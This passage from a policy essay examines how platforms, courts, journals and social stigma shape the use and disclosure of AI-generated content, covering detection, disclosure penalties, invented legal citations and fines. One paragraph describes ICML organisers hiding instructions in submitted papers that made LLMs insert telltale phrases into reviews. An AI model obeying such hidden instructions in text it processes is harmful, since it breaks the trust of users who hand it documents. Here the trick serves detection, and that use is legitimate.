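Detection errors do more harm when a platform refuses generated songs altogether. Tidal has been receiving up to 85,000 generated songs a day, or 43% of submissions, which implies that about 110,000 others are made at least partly by people. If its detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those, Tidal would reject about 110 a day by mistake. A teenager submitting a first song may never learn why it was rejected, whereas an established band can call its label.

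Payment thresholds are fairer in one respect, since nobody has to judge who made the song. At typical royalty rates, Spotify's minimum costs an unknown singer only a few dollars a year, while a content farm with 100,000 barely played songs, subject to the same minimum, loses that amount on each of them. Refundable deposits could work similarly for magazines if editors returned the money for every genuine submission, including the ones they rejected. A beginner would have to put up a dollar for a few weeks, but would lose it only if an editor mistook her story for machine-generated text.

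### What the platforms stand to gain

Platforms do not always want less generated content. Gao and colleagues found that 17 of the 40 platforms they studied offered their own AI tools, most of them for making posts, pictures or videos. Kotzer notes that Google has put millions into companies that make AI-generated videos for YouTube, and Spotify is reportedly preparing an AI remixing feature. Platforms need content to show between advertisements, and generated videos can hold attention as well as other videos.

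YouTube pays creators roughly half of the advertising income from their videos and keeps the rest. If Kapwing's figure of 117 million dollars is what the 278 channels received, YouTube earned a similar sum from them. Other platforms lose money on AI-generated content. A song with no plays takes up storage without bringing in a subscriber, and Steam's reviewers have to check games that hardly anyone will buy. That may explain why Tidal, which earns most of its income from subscriptions, bans content that YouTube allows but doesn't pay for. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* notes that Rednote's limits on unlabelled AI posts also suit its business.

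Demonetising a channel can be profitable for the platform. Since late 2020, YouTube's terms have allowed it to show advertisements on videos whose makers receive no share. If it does so on a channel it has demonetised, it keeps all the income and viewers still see its filler. An outside auditor could check this by recording whether demonetised channels still carry advertisements and how often YouTube recommends them.

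## Stigma, disclosure and professional discipline

A platform that profits from filler may have little reason to remove it, but readers, colleagues and professional bodies can still penalize the publisher through social norms, which are shared expectations about how people should behave, backed by disapproval of those who break them. In the earlier calculation, this disapproval is *S*, the loss of standing, and it can apply to filler that breaks no law.

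People hold two easily confused norms about generated text: that it is wrong to deceive readers with it or publish it unchecked, and that it is wrong to use a model at all, even openly and for accurate work. The second norm may deter some careless publishing, but it also penalises someone who has a model tidy up an honest letter.

The word "slop" serves both norms. It meant soft mud in the eighteenth century and later food waste for pigs, and by about 2023 internet forums were applying it to AI output. In May 2024 the programmer Simon Willison promoted it on his blog as a counterpart to "spam". He reserved it for content that is mindlessly generated and pushed on people who didn't ask for it, so a checked text that somebody wanted would not qualify. Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its 2025 word of the year and also included low quality in its definition. Everyday use is looser. One headline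 about Tidal's ban called all 29 million tracks slop, although Tidal's test was whether AI had made them, and some may have been good.

### What it costs to admit using AI

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it, did not prevent the loss of trust. LeeYouk and Karahalios note that trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so people who obeyed a labelling law would still be trusted less.

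The penalty for disclosing AI use varies. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews the disclosure experiments and finds that disclosure in advertising sometimes hurt and sometimes helped. All the evidence it reviews comes from American, Dutch and British samples.

Judgments at work follow a similar pattern. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, and Dolan (2025) describes their designs in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one experiment, 1,215 participants read about employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody, and rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups. In another, 1,718 people chose between job candidates and earned more if their choice performed well. Participants who did not use AI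 tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who did.

The penalty also depends on the task. When Reif and colleagues described digital work that plainly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, the penalty disappeared. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people judged AI use harshly for personal messages, even when the user admitted it, and much less harshly for code or schedules. But in Acar, Gai and colleagues' *Research* (2025), reviewers who believed AI had helped with a piece of code rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, although all reviewers saw the same code. Most of these ratings are first impressions of strangers, and Reif suspects the penalty is weaker among people who know each other's work.

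Ratings cost the rater nothing, so Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would pay to punish. Strangers had earned a one-pound bonus by counting small pictures in five grids, some of them with an LLM's help. Then 491 British participants each received 40 pence, which they could spend to destroy the strangers' bonuses without gaining anything themselves. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of a bonus.

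| Grids solved with the LLM | Bonus destroyed when use was observed | Bonus destroyed when use was self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 of 5 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

The strangers had permission to use the model, its answers were correct and nobody had to read anything, so this is mostly stigma against AI use itself. But counting pictures is very different from writing, and participants saw every level of use side by side, which probably drew attention to the differences.

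### Admission compared with exposure

Being found out is worse. Schilke reports that trust falls furthest when a third party reveals the AI use, for example with a detector. If admission costs *A* in lost standing, exposure costs *E*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, keeping quiet pays when

*qE* < *A*

If exposure is 1.5 times as harmful to a person as admission, silence is the better choice unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. If exposure is ten times as harmful, admission is the better choice once that chance is above 10%. A profession that wants candour can therefore improve detection, punish concealment more severely or treat people who admit use more leniently. General disapproval of AI discourages candour by raising *A*, the harm from admission.

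The bonus experiment suggests that admitting LLM use reduces the penalty only slightly. People who admitted using the LLM for every grid lost 32% of their bonus, compared with 36% for those whose use was observed. Claiming to have used no AI backfired slightly, presumably because some participants did not believe it. Niszczota and Grützner gave no one the option of saying nothing, which is what most people would do outside a laboratory.

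*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) quotes one user who would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools" and describes another who feared that colleagues would discount a real contribution to the code. Researchers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often described disclosure in academic papers as an honour system, because nobody verifies it.

### Undisclosed AI in American newspapers

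Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them, a little over half as fully machine-written and the rest as mixed. False alarms can explain only a small part of this, since Pangram flagged just five of 5,029 opinion pieces published too early to show any effect of ChatGPT. Pangram's makers took part in the study, but a rival detector gave the same result for 88% of a test sample.

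The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed any use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under conditions, and two banned it.

We would expect this silence if writers feared the disclosure penalty, but the audit cannot show that this fear caused it. Most of the writers worked for papers with no published rule to follow, and some of those with mixed articles may have used a model only for edits they thought too minor to mention.

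Undisclosed use would matter less if editors had checked the text. Russell and colleagues found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of 100 articles flagged as fully machine-written, compared with 5 of 100 classed as human. Some of the difference may reflect thinly staffed newsrooms, since papers with a circulation below 100,000 had 9.3% of their articles flagged, against 1.7% at larger papers.

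Prominent writers did not always disclose their use of LLMs either. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 but only 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged pieces came from guest writers, including senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates. Pangram flagged almost none of the regular columnists' pieces.

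### "Human-made" certificates

When readers dislike AI and suspect that unlabelled text may be AI-written, people who write without it have a reason to say so. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. To use it, an author signs a licence agreement declaring that a person wrote the text, though minor uses of AI such as spell-checking are allowed. The Guild owns the mark and can act against people who misuse it, but it relies on the author's word. The "Not By AI" badge is even less strict, since creators decide for themselves whether at least 90% of their work is human. Books By People, a British scheme, is stricter because it questions publishers about their procedures and samples their books.

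Most such certificates therefore show only that somebody made a promise. A content farm risks almost nothing by lying, while a known novelist would risk a career, so the mark is most believable on books by well-known authors, which need it least. LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed only six people, some of whom worried about strategic claims and about what counts as "human-made". Drafts, notes and recordings of the work in progress are better evidence, but somebody has to examine them.

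Buyers probably would not pay much more for books certified as human-written. In a 2025 experiment, Martin Abel and Reed Johnson gave people the first half of a short story by GPT-4, telling some that AI had written it and others that a human had. Readers could then give up part of their participation fee to see the ending. Both groups gave up about the same amount and spent about as long reading, even though those who believed AI had written the story rated it lower. Around 40% of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story. What people say about AI may therefore be a poor guide to what they buy. However, the experiment used only one story and did not test a certificate, and nobody appears to have published sales figures for certified books.

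### Invented citations in court

Courts can reinforce disapproval with fines and the threat of a lost licence. The New York lawyers of 2023 had to pay 5,000 dollars, and newspapers around the world covered their mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, which he later considered naive. Langham (2026) reports 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July.

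These totals come from a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which covers decisions about invented citations and other hallucinated material. He had found 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin does not think that is very many, all things considered.

The penalties have grown. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counted at least $145,000 in American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026. Nearly all of it came from two matters, with a combined $109,700 in Oregon and a $30,000 fine from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Some judges have also imposed non-monetary penalties. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that one judge ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in the other side's fees and recommended that the Alabama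 State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. In September a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts case, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Small fines alone might not be enough to make lawyers check their citations. As a rough calculation, suppose that checking a brief takes an hour worth 300 dollars, that one unchecked brief in 50 contains an invented case, and that somebody notices half of these. A lawyer who skips the check is then caught once in 100 briefs, so one who thinks only about money will check if the total loss from being caught exceeds 30,000 dollars. The Sixth Circuit's fine was that large, but few others are. When the fine is smaller, lost clients and a damaged reputation have to account for the rest of the loss.

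Courts also often punish errors more severely when they are concealed, which makes sense if they want candour. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets the starting point for the consequences, while delay, concealment and blaming others often affect how severe they become. Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has told lawyers that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI", in an order quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

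Decisions take time to reach Charlotin's database, which may be the only reason its recent counts are falling. It lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 on 29 December 2025. The database now has 944 decisions from before 2026 (today's total minus the four quarterly figures), so Charlotin must have added about a quarter of those later. The third quarter needs only 86 late additions to match the first.

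If the fall is real, fines may not be the reason. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. Newer legal tools that search real databases could still have helped, though they could also replace invented cases with real ones that don't support the argument, which are harder to spot.

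A better test of deterrence would compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. Both groups use the same chatbots, but only lawyers can lose a licence, so if discipline deters them, their cases should fall faster. Researchers could make this comparison with Charlotin's database, which records who used the AI. In the United States, Langham counts 405 cases by self-represented people in 2026 and 256 by lawyers. In Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% of entries involve self-represented people and 18% involve lawyers, though some entries are only suspected cases.

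The threat of punishment does not address why people without a lawyer cite invented cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they often don't know that AI can invent cases and have no access to commercial legal databases. Some courts now expect the other side to catch the mistakes. The ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, but did not penalise him. This expectation makes detection more likely, but it also makes careful litigants pay to check the citations of careless opponents.

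### Papers, conferences and Wikipedia

LLMs invent far more citations for scientists than for lawyers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references from 2025 do not exist. Journals and the moderators of preprints (papers posted before peer review) caught only a fraction of them. Scientific reviewers gain almost nothing by checking every reference, unlike opposing lawyers, who can win an advantage in court by finding a false citation.

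arXiv, the main preprint site for physics and computer science, has responded with entry rules and bans. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs that section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof that nobody checked the model's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks to its user. After the ban, they must get each paper through peer review before posting it. arXiv does not appear to have published the number of authors it has banned.

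In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let some reviewers use LLMs and had others agree not to. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make a model insert particular phrases into any review it wrote. They reported finding the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs, and rejected 497 papers that these people had submitted, including some with co-authors who had broken no rule. This method catches only reviewers who give the whole file to a model and don't notice the odd phrases, so more reviewers probably broke the agreement. The organisers had unusually good evidence, and they only had to judge whether reviewers had broken a promise, which is easier than judging whether a review relied too heavily on AI.

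English Wikipedia's volunteer editors first restricted unchecked LLM text and later most LLM writing. Deleting an article normally takes a week of discussion, but since August 2025 administrators have been able to delete a page immediately if it shows that nobody reviewed an LLM's output, for example because it addresses the person who requested the text or cites books that don't exist. In March 2026 the editors banned using LLMs to write or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit one's own text or to translate, and a human must check the output in both cases.

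### Why discipline needs an identity

Suppose a suspended lawyer loses a year's income of 150,000 dollars, while a fake reviewer loses an account that costs 20 dollars to replace. If each has one chance in 1,000 of being caught, the expected loss is 150 dollars for the lawyer and two cents for the reviewer. Better detection would do little to deter the reviewer, because even certain exposure would cost only 20 dollars per account, and each account may be used for many reviews.

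Discipline can work without a legal name. Many Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, but an editor with ten years of contributions and the trust of colleagues has a reputation to lose under that pseudonym. Someone who registered this morning has no such reputation and can come back under another name. Self-represented litigants appear under their legal names but have no professional standing at stake, though a judge can still impose costs on them or dismiss their claims.

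Concern for reputation is not enough to deter misuse when detection is unlikely, as the guest columnists show. Lawyers face opponents who search for their mistakes and judges who publish them. Newspaper readers rarely have the means to prove that a model wrote a senator's article, and the newspaper may prefer not to ask whether one did.

### People who bear the cost unfairly

General stigma falls on people who have good reasons to use a model. A Portuguese-speaking researcher who has an LLM correct her English risks losing trust if she says so. Schilke and Reimann found that specifying that AI was used only for proofreading did not prevent this loss. If she says nothing, a detector may expose her. Russell and colleagues' audit flagged 31% of newspaper articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8% of those in English. The researchers suspect that bilingual local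 papers depend more on translation and other automation. Shaming these papers into stopping could leave some readers with less local news in their own language.

Disabled people, such as the YouTube creator with ALS who needs a synthetic voice, can face a similar choice. But not all of them want an exemption. In September 2024 NaNoWriMo, the organisation behind an annual novel-writing challenge, said that condemning AI altogether had "classist and ableist undertones". Many writers objected, including some disabled writers who were insulted by the suggestion that they needed a machine to write. Using a model to type, spell or speak is easier to defend than having it invent the story, but a blunt norm against AI discourages both.

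Acar and colleagues found that observers also imposed a harsher competence penalty on women and on older workers for the same use of AI in coding. Members of these groups who avoid AI in response lose its help, and those who hide their use take a larger risk than their colleagues.

Suspicion of AI use can also harm people who used none. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon reviews in which readers accuse books of AI authorship without a label or verifiable origin as evidence. In May 2023 an instructor at a Texas university pasted students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades based on its answers, although ChatGPT cannot reliably identify its own writing. An innocent student can offer drafts or a version history, if she kept them. The experiment with the bonuses found a small penalty from such suspicion. People who reported using no AI,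 whether truthfully or falsely, lost about two percentage points more than people who were observed not using it.

Rules against verifiable failures, such as citing a case that doesn't exist, avoid much of this unfairness. They apply regardless of who or what wrote the brief, so they don't penalize a lawyer who used AI and checked its work. Wikipedia's ban on AI writing is harder to apply fairly because some people write like an LLM. Its policy acknowledges this and requires more than stylistic signs before editors impose sanctions.

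## How the levers strengthen or weaken one another

Stigma can undermine a law that requires writers to label LLM-generated content, because writers who expect disapproval have a reason to hide that they used an LLM.

### When disclosure pays

The earlier comparison of admission with exposure left out formal penalties. Suppose a creator who discloses AI use loses standing worth *s*, while one who hides it has a chance *q* of being caught, which brings a penalty *F* and a loss of standing *h*. Disclosure is the cheaper choice when

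*q* > *s* / (*F* + *h*)

The table shows how this threshold moves, using invented numbers.

| Case | *s* | *F* | *h* | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 100 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Both kinds of stigma double | 40 | 100 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Only the stigma of exposure doubles | 20 | 100 | 60 | 0.13 |
| The stigma of admission halves | 10 | 100 | 30 | 0.08 |
| There is no formal penalty | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0.67 |

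More stigma can reduce disclosure. Doubling both kinds of stigma raises the threshold for disclosure because the penalty stays the same. If creators' chances of exposure are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the share who disclose falls from 69% to 50%.

The result reverses if *F* + *h* grows by a larger proportion than *s*. For example, if *s* doubled to 40, *h* would have to rise from 30 to more than 160 to make disclosure more attractive than it was at the start. Stigma can also encourage disclosure by raising *q*, if disapproving readers look harder for signs of AI. It may also lead some people not to use a model at all, an effect the threshold doesn't include.

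Without a formal penalty, whether a writer gains by disclosing LLM use depends on how much worse it is to be exposed than to admit it. Niszczota and Grützner found only a small difference in their bonus experiment. With a difference that small, a writer would gain by disclosing only if the chance of exposure were above about 0.9, so hardly anyone would gain.

The loss from admitting AI use, *s*, varies widely. In *How to Disclose*, Wang (2026) studied what happened after the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring projects to disclose their use of AI. Projects involving AI then raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. For a project that would otherwise have raised 10,000 dollars, *s* is about 4,000 dollars. Even if the creator would lose the whole 10,000 dollars by being exposed, disclosure would leave them better off only if the chance of exposure was above 40%. The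 loss was smaller when the disclosure was explicit and seemed authentic, so creators have some control over *s*.

At the other extreme, *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found no disclosure penalty among professional programmers reviewing code, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. The disclosure named a person as the author and AI as an assistant, so the result may not apply to work a model did alone.

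When detection is unlikely, even a small *s* is enough to discourage disclosure. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. Yet machine-written text grew as fast in those journals as in the others. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate was rising, but they estimated that in early 2025 only one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed signs of it. Fear of stigma is only one possible reason. Some policies were new, and some authors may not have known about them or may not have thought that light editing counted.

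Economists have become more open about at least some uses of AI. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, found that disclosure in economics working papers rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one paper in five between July and October 2026. About four-fifths of the disclosures that could be classified mentioned tasks such as coding, data work or analysis. Of the papers that a detector flagged for AI-like prose, only about one in eight disclosed any AI use. The detector makes mistakes, but the pattern suggests that economists more readily disclose uses that carry less stigma.

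Asking directly about AI use may encourage disclosure. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, 39% said they would disclose AI use only if a client asked, and 7% said they would not disclose it at all. Once a client asks, hiding AI use requires a lie, which should raise *h*. But clients rarely gave the freelancers clear rules about using AI.

None of this applies to a fraudster with a throwaway account, who has almost nothing to lose by hiding AI use and would defeat the purpose of a fake review by labelling it as AI-generated.

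### Disclosure rules compared with detection

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models the same decision on a platform that sets its own rules to maximise profit. Each creator makes one item, by hand or with AI. A handmade item has a quality of 1, while an AI item has a quality of *v* and costs less to make. A creator's income rises with the quality viewers perceive, and the platform takes a share. Viewers value an item labelled as AI at a fraction *f* of its quality. This fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across creators, since viewers may mind AI more in a personal essay than in a weather report.

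Under detection alone, the platform labels the AI content that its detector finds and imposes no further penalty. Under a disclosure rule, creators must label AI content themselves. If the detector catches someone who didn't, she pays a penalty *p* and viewers discount her item by a further factor *k*. With a detector that is right with probability *β*, a creator who uses AI will disclose it if

*fv* > *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*

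The left side is the value of a labelled item. The right side is the average of a hidden item's value if the detector catches it and its value if the detector misses it.

For their charts, Wu and colleagues assume that the detector is right 60% of the time, that viewers take a further 20% off the value of exposed items, that the platform keeps 30% of the income and that a handmade item costs 0.5 to produce. Suppose also that AI matches human quality at half the cost. Their equations then give these results:

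| | Detection alone | Disclosure rule without a penalty | Disclosure rule with a penalty of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators who work by hand | 40% | 51% | 64% |
| Creators who use AI and disclose it | None | 23% | 36% |
| Creators who use AI and don't disclose it | 60% | 26% | None |
| Share of all items that are AI-made but unlabelled | 24% | 11% | None |

In this example, a penalty equal to 11% of a creator's income from a handmade item is enough to stop creators from hiding their AI use. About half of those who would have hidden it disclose it instead, and the other half go back to working by hand. Compared with detection alone, the platform earns about 5% more and creators together earn about 11% less.

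More generally, Wu and colleagues find that the disclosure rule is more profitable for the platform only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. When AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages AI use and does little to improve the content. When AI content is very good, labels lead viewers to undervalue it, and the platform's most profitable penalty for concealment falls to zero. The rule always makes AI use more transparent and lowers creators' total profit, but it raises average quality only if AI content is worse than human content.

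Under a disclosure rule, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit once AI content is good enough, because it exposes AI content that viewers would otherwise have enjoyed. A regulator therefore can't assume that platforms will improve their detectors voluntarily.

The model omits much of the harm that labelling is supposed to limit. Each creator makes only one item, so nobody can flood the platform. Viewers in the model care only about quality, which means a convincing fraud counts as good content. The model also assumes that human creators can correct a false flag without effort or expense, although many platforms offer no clear way to appeal. The results are more useful for understanding ordinary creators' choices than for setting penalties for scammers.

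### Law, private values and reputation

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, offer a broader theory of how penalties and reputation interact. People in their model decide whether to do something that costs them effort but benefits others, such as checking a machine-written text before publishing it. In simplified notation, a person does it if

*b* + *y* + *R* ≥ *c*

where *b* is the private satisfaction of doing right, *y* the reward for acting or the fine avoided, *R* the gain in reputation and *c* the cost. Other people cannot see *b*, so they infer it from behaviour:

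*R* = *m*(*A*₁ − *A*₀)

Here *A*₁ is the average public-spiritedness of people who act, *A*₀ is the average for people who don't, and *m* measures how visible the behaviour is and how much people care about their image.

The size of *R* depends on how common the behaviour is. If public-spiritedness follows a bell curve and half the population acts, the average person who acts is 1.60 standard deviations more public-spirited than the average person who doesn't. The difference rises to 2.17 if 95% act, because the few who don't are conspicuously selfish, or if only 5% act, because those few are conspicuously generous.

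An incentive therefore strengthens the effect of reputation when most people already behave well. A fine that raises compliance from 80% to 95% increases the difference in reputation between people who comply and people who don't from 1.75 to 2.17, so breaking the rule carries more stigma. When few people behave well, an incentive reduces the honour they gain by doing so. A reward that raises participation from 5% to 20% reduces the difference from 2.17 to 1.75, which cancels part of the reward's effect.

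Lawyers' citations probably belong to the first case. Most briefs cite real decisions, so a lawyer who cites an invented one stands out, and fines that make checking even more common should increase the disgrace. Disclosure fits the theory less well. An author who admits using AI shows that she is honest, but readers may think less of her for using it. The model has only one hidden trait, so it can't represent both inferences.

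A law can also change behaviour by revealing what lawmakers know. Bénabou and Tirole show that if people underestimate the harm, lawmakers should set a tougher penalty than they otherwise would, to signal that the harm is serious. If people underestimate how many others comply, a milder penalty works better, because a severe one suggests that violations are common. Severe fines for missing AI labels might therefore convince publishers either that labels matter or that hardly anyone uses them.

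A rule may also work better when the people it binds have chosen it. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which mild fines significantly raised contributions to a common fund when the participants had voted for them, but had no effect when the experimenters imposed them. This is a reason to let professions and online communities write some of their own rules on AI.

In this theory an incentive can reduce the reputation people gain from good behaviour, but it never reduces good behaviour overall. It can do so only if people also differ in how much they care about money or image, as they do in Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*. The incentive then makes it harder to tell why somebody behaved well, and the loss of reputation can outweigh the incentive.

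### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) recorded how many parents collected their children late at ten private centres over 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week until the start of the seventeenth, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late.

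| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness among parents roughly doubled after the fine was introduced and did not fall when it ended. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness, but now thought they were buying a service. Another is that they had feared something worse, such as losing their place, and took the small fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation.

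The study covered only ten centres in one part of a city, and the researchers followed them for just four weeks after the fine ended. They also expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The effect does not always appear, since a fine made people less willing to be late when they answered survey questions about a similar situation.

*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) helps explain why results differ. Participants accepted payment for a task, and if they failed to do it, a partner had to do extra work. Fines paid to the partner had no effect on average, because they made public-spirited participants less likely to do the task and selfish ones more likely. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, and so could not pass for compensation, it made public-spirited participants more likely to do the task.

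For generated text, this suggests that small, predictable charges are risky where people already feel an obligation. If a journal charged 50 dollars for an undisclosed use of AI, more authors might choose to pay rather than disclose. ByteDance already sells something similar in China, where Dreamina's subscribers can remove the visible watermark. The risk is much smaller with content farms and fraudsters, who have few scruples to weaken and already treat a fine as a cost, so the fine needs to be high enough to deter them.

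### Combinations that work

Disclosure is most attractive when *q*, *F* and *h* are high and *s* is low, and different groups influence these variables. Lawmakers can raise *q* by requiring providers to mark their output. Platforms can raise *F* by withholding income or closing accounts. Readers and colleagues can raise *h* by condemning people who deceive them, and lower *s* by accepting those who use AI openly.

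In the starting case, a 10% chance of exposure was too low to make disclosure worthwhile. If the platform doubled its penalty to 200 and the stigma of admission fell to 10, the threshold would drop from 15% to 4%, and a 10% chance would be enough without any improvement in the mark or the detector.

A platform can also work against the law by penalising the label. Suppose it withholds income worth 30 from all AI content, whether the creator discloses it or the platform finds it. In the starting case, *s* becomes 50 and *F* becomes 130, so the threshold rises to 0.31. Medium's refusal to pay for AI content and Tidal's ban on fully generated songs give uploaders this reason to lie. YouTube keeps *s* low by promising not to penalise disclosure, and its separate rule against mass-produced videos makes that promise safer.

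Watermarks and declarations also work better together. A watermark shows that a model probably handled the text, which may be acceptable. But if the person who posted it also declared that no AI was involved, the platform has evidence that the declaration was false. The declaration form would need to distinguish using AI to write from using it to translate or proofread, or honest people would give misleading answers. Platforms would also need access to the providers' detectors, which most providers still restrict.

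However, higher penalties make detection errors more harmful. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human writers, raising the penalty *F* from 100 to 200 doubles their expected loss per item from 1 to 2. Platforms that raise penalties therefore need a workable appeals process, especially if they rely on style detectors.

Two machine-learning conferences have tried to punish deceit without banning AI. ICML punished only reviewers who had broken a promise not to use LLMs. It rejected papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers, and those papers made up about 2% of all submissions, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). For an academic, a rejected paper is a large penalty (*F*), and the hidden instructions gave the organisers an unusually good way to raise the chance of detection (*q*).

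The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) lets authors use LLMs if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output, and it announced that it would reject papers that used LLMs extensively without disclosure. But Cao cites a check of 300 ICLR submissions in which at least 50 contained invented citations that three to five reviewers had missed. Those 300 may not be typical, but they show that even a sensible penalty has little effect if nobody checks for violations.

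### Displacement

A strict rule may push harmful content to other outlets. A deployer will move if the return elsewhere, after costs and expected penalties, is higher by more than the cost of moving. Disclosure rules differ between outlets. Wu and colleagues note that Meta and YouTube require creators to disclose some AI content, while X, Reddit and Bluesky do not.

A rule can still work when some of the content it bans moves elsewhere. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 items, 600 of them reappear on other sites, and each gets a quarter of its former audience there. Readers then see only 15% as much of this content as before. The rule would achieve much less if the new sites had equally large audiences, or if a scammer needed to reach only one victim.

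When one platform removes mass-produced content, less of it may move to other platforms than one would expect, because it is already there. For example, if a distributor sends songs to many music services at once, the songs that Tidal deletes are already on other services. Displacement is more likely when the deployer has to choose where to spend limited time or money, as a propagandist does when building convincing accounts.

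Whether a company can avoid a law by moving abroad depends on whether the law applies where the company is based or where people use its product. The EU's marking duty applies to output used in the EU, so a provider can't escape it by moving its office, though the duty can be hard to enforce against a small company abroad. Users can also bring unmarked content into a country, as in China with videos from ByteDance's foreign service. Measures aimed at advertisers, app stores and payment companies are harder to avoid by moving, because many outlets in different countries depend on the same few firms.

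Open-weight models let deployers avoid a provider's marks without changing country or platform, so a stricter marking rule can be counterproductive. Suppose 80% of fake reviews come from marked models and a detector finds 80% of those, or 64% of all fake reviews. If a stronger watermark raises the detection rate for marked text to 95%, but publicity about it drives more fraudsters to unmarked models and the marked share falls to 60%, the detector finds only 57% of all fake reviews. Booking sites can limit this loss by also requiring proof of a stay, which works whichever model wrote the review.

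## Email spam as a precedent

Email spam is the closest precedent for bulk generated text, and spammers have spent some thirty years evading laws, payment blocks and filters. Sending a message costs almost nothing, the senders are hard to identify, and the recipients bear most of the burden. Researchers also know more about spam than about generated text, because they have watched spammers at work.

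### What a spam message earns

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) that criminals controlled remotely. Storm's operators sent their orders through relays. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the spam emails so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. They counted a sale whenever a visitor tried to pay.

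| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 24% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 1 in 7,860 |
| Sales | 28 | 1 in 376 |

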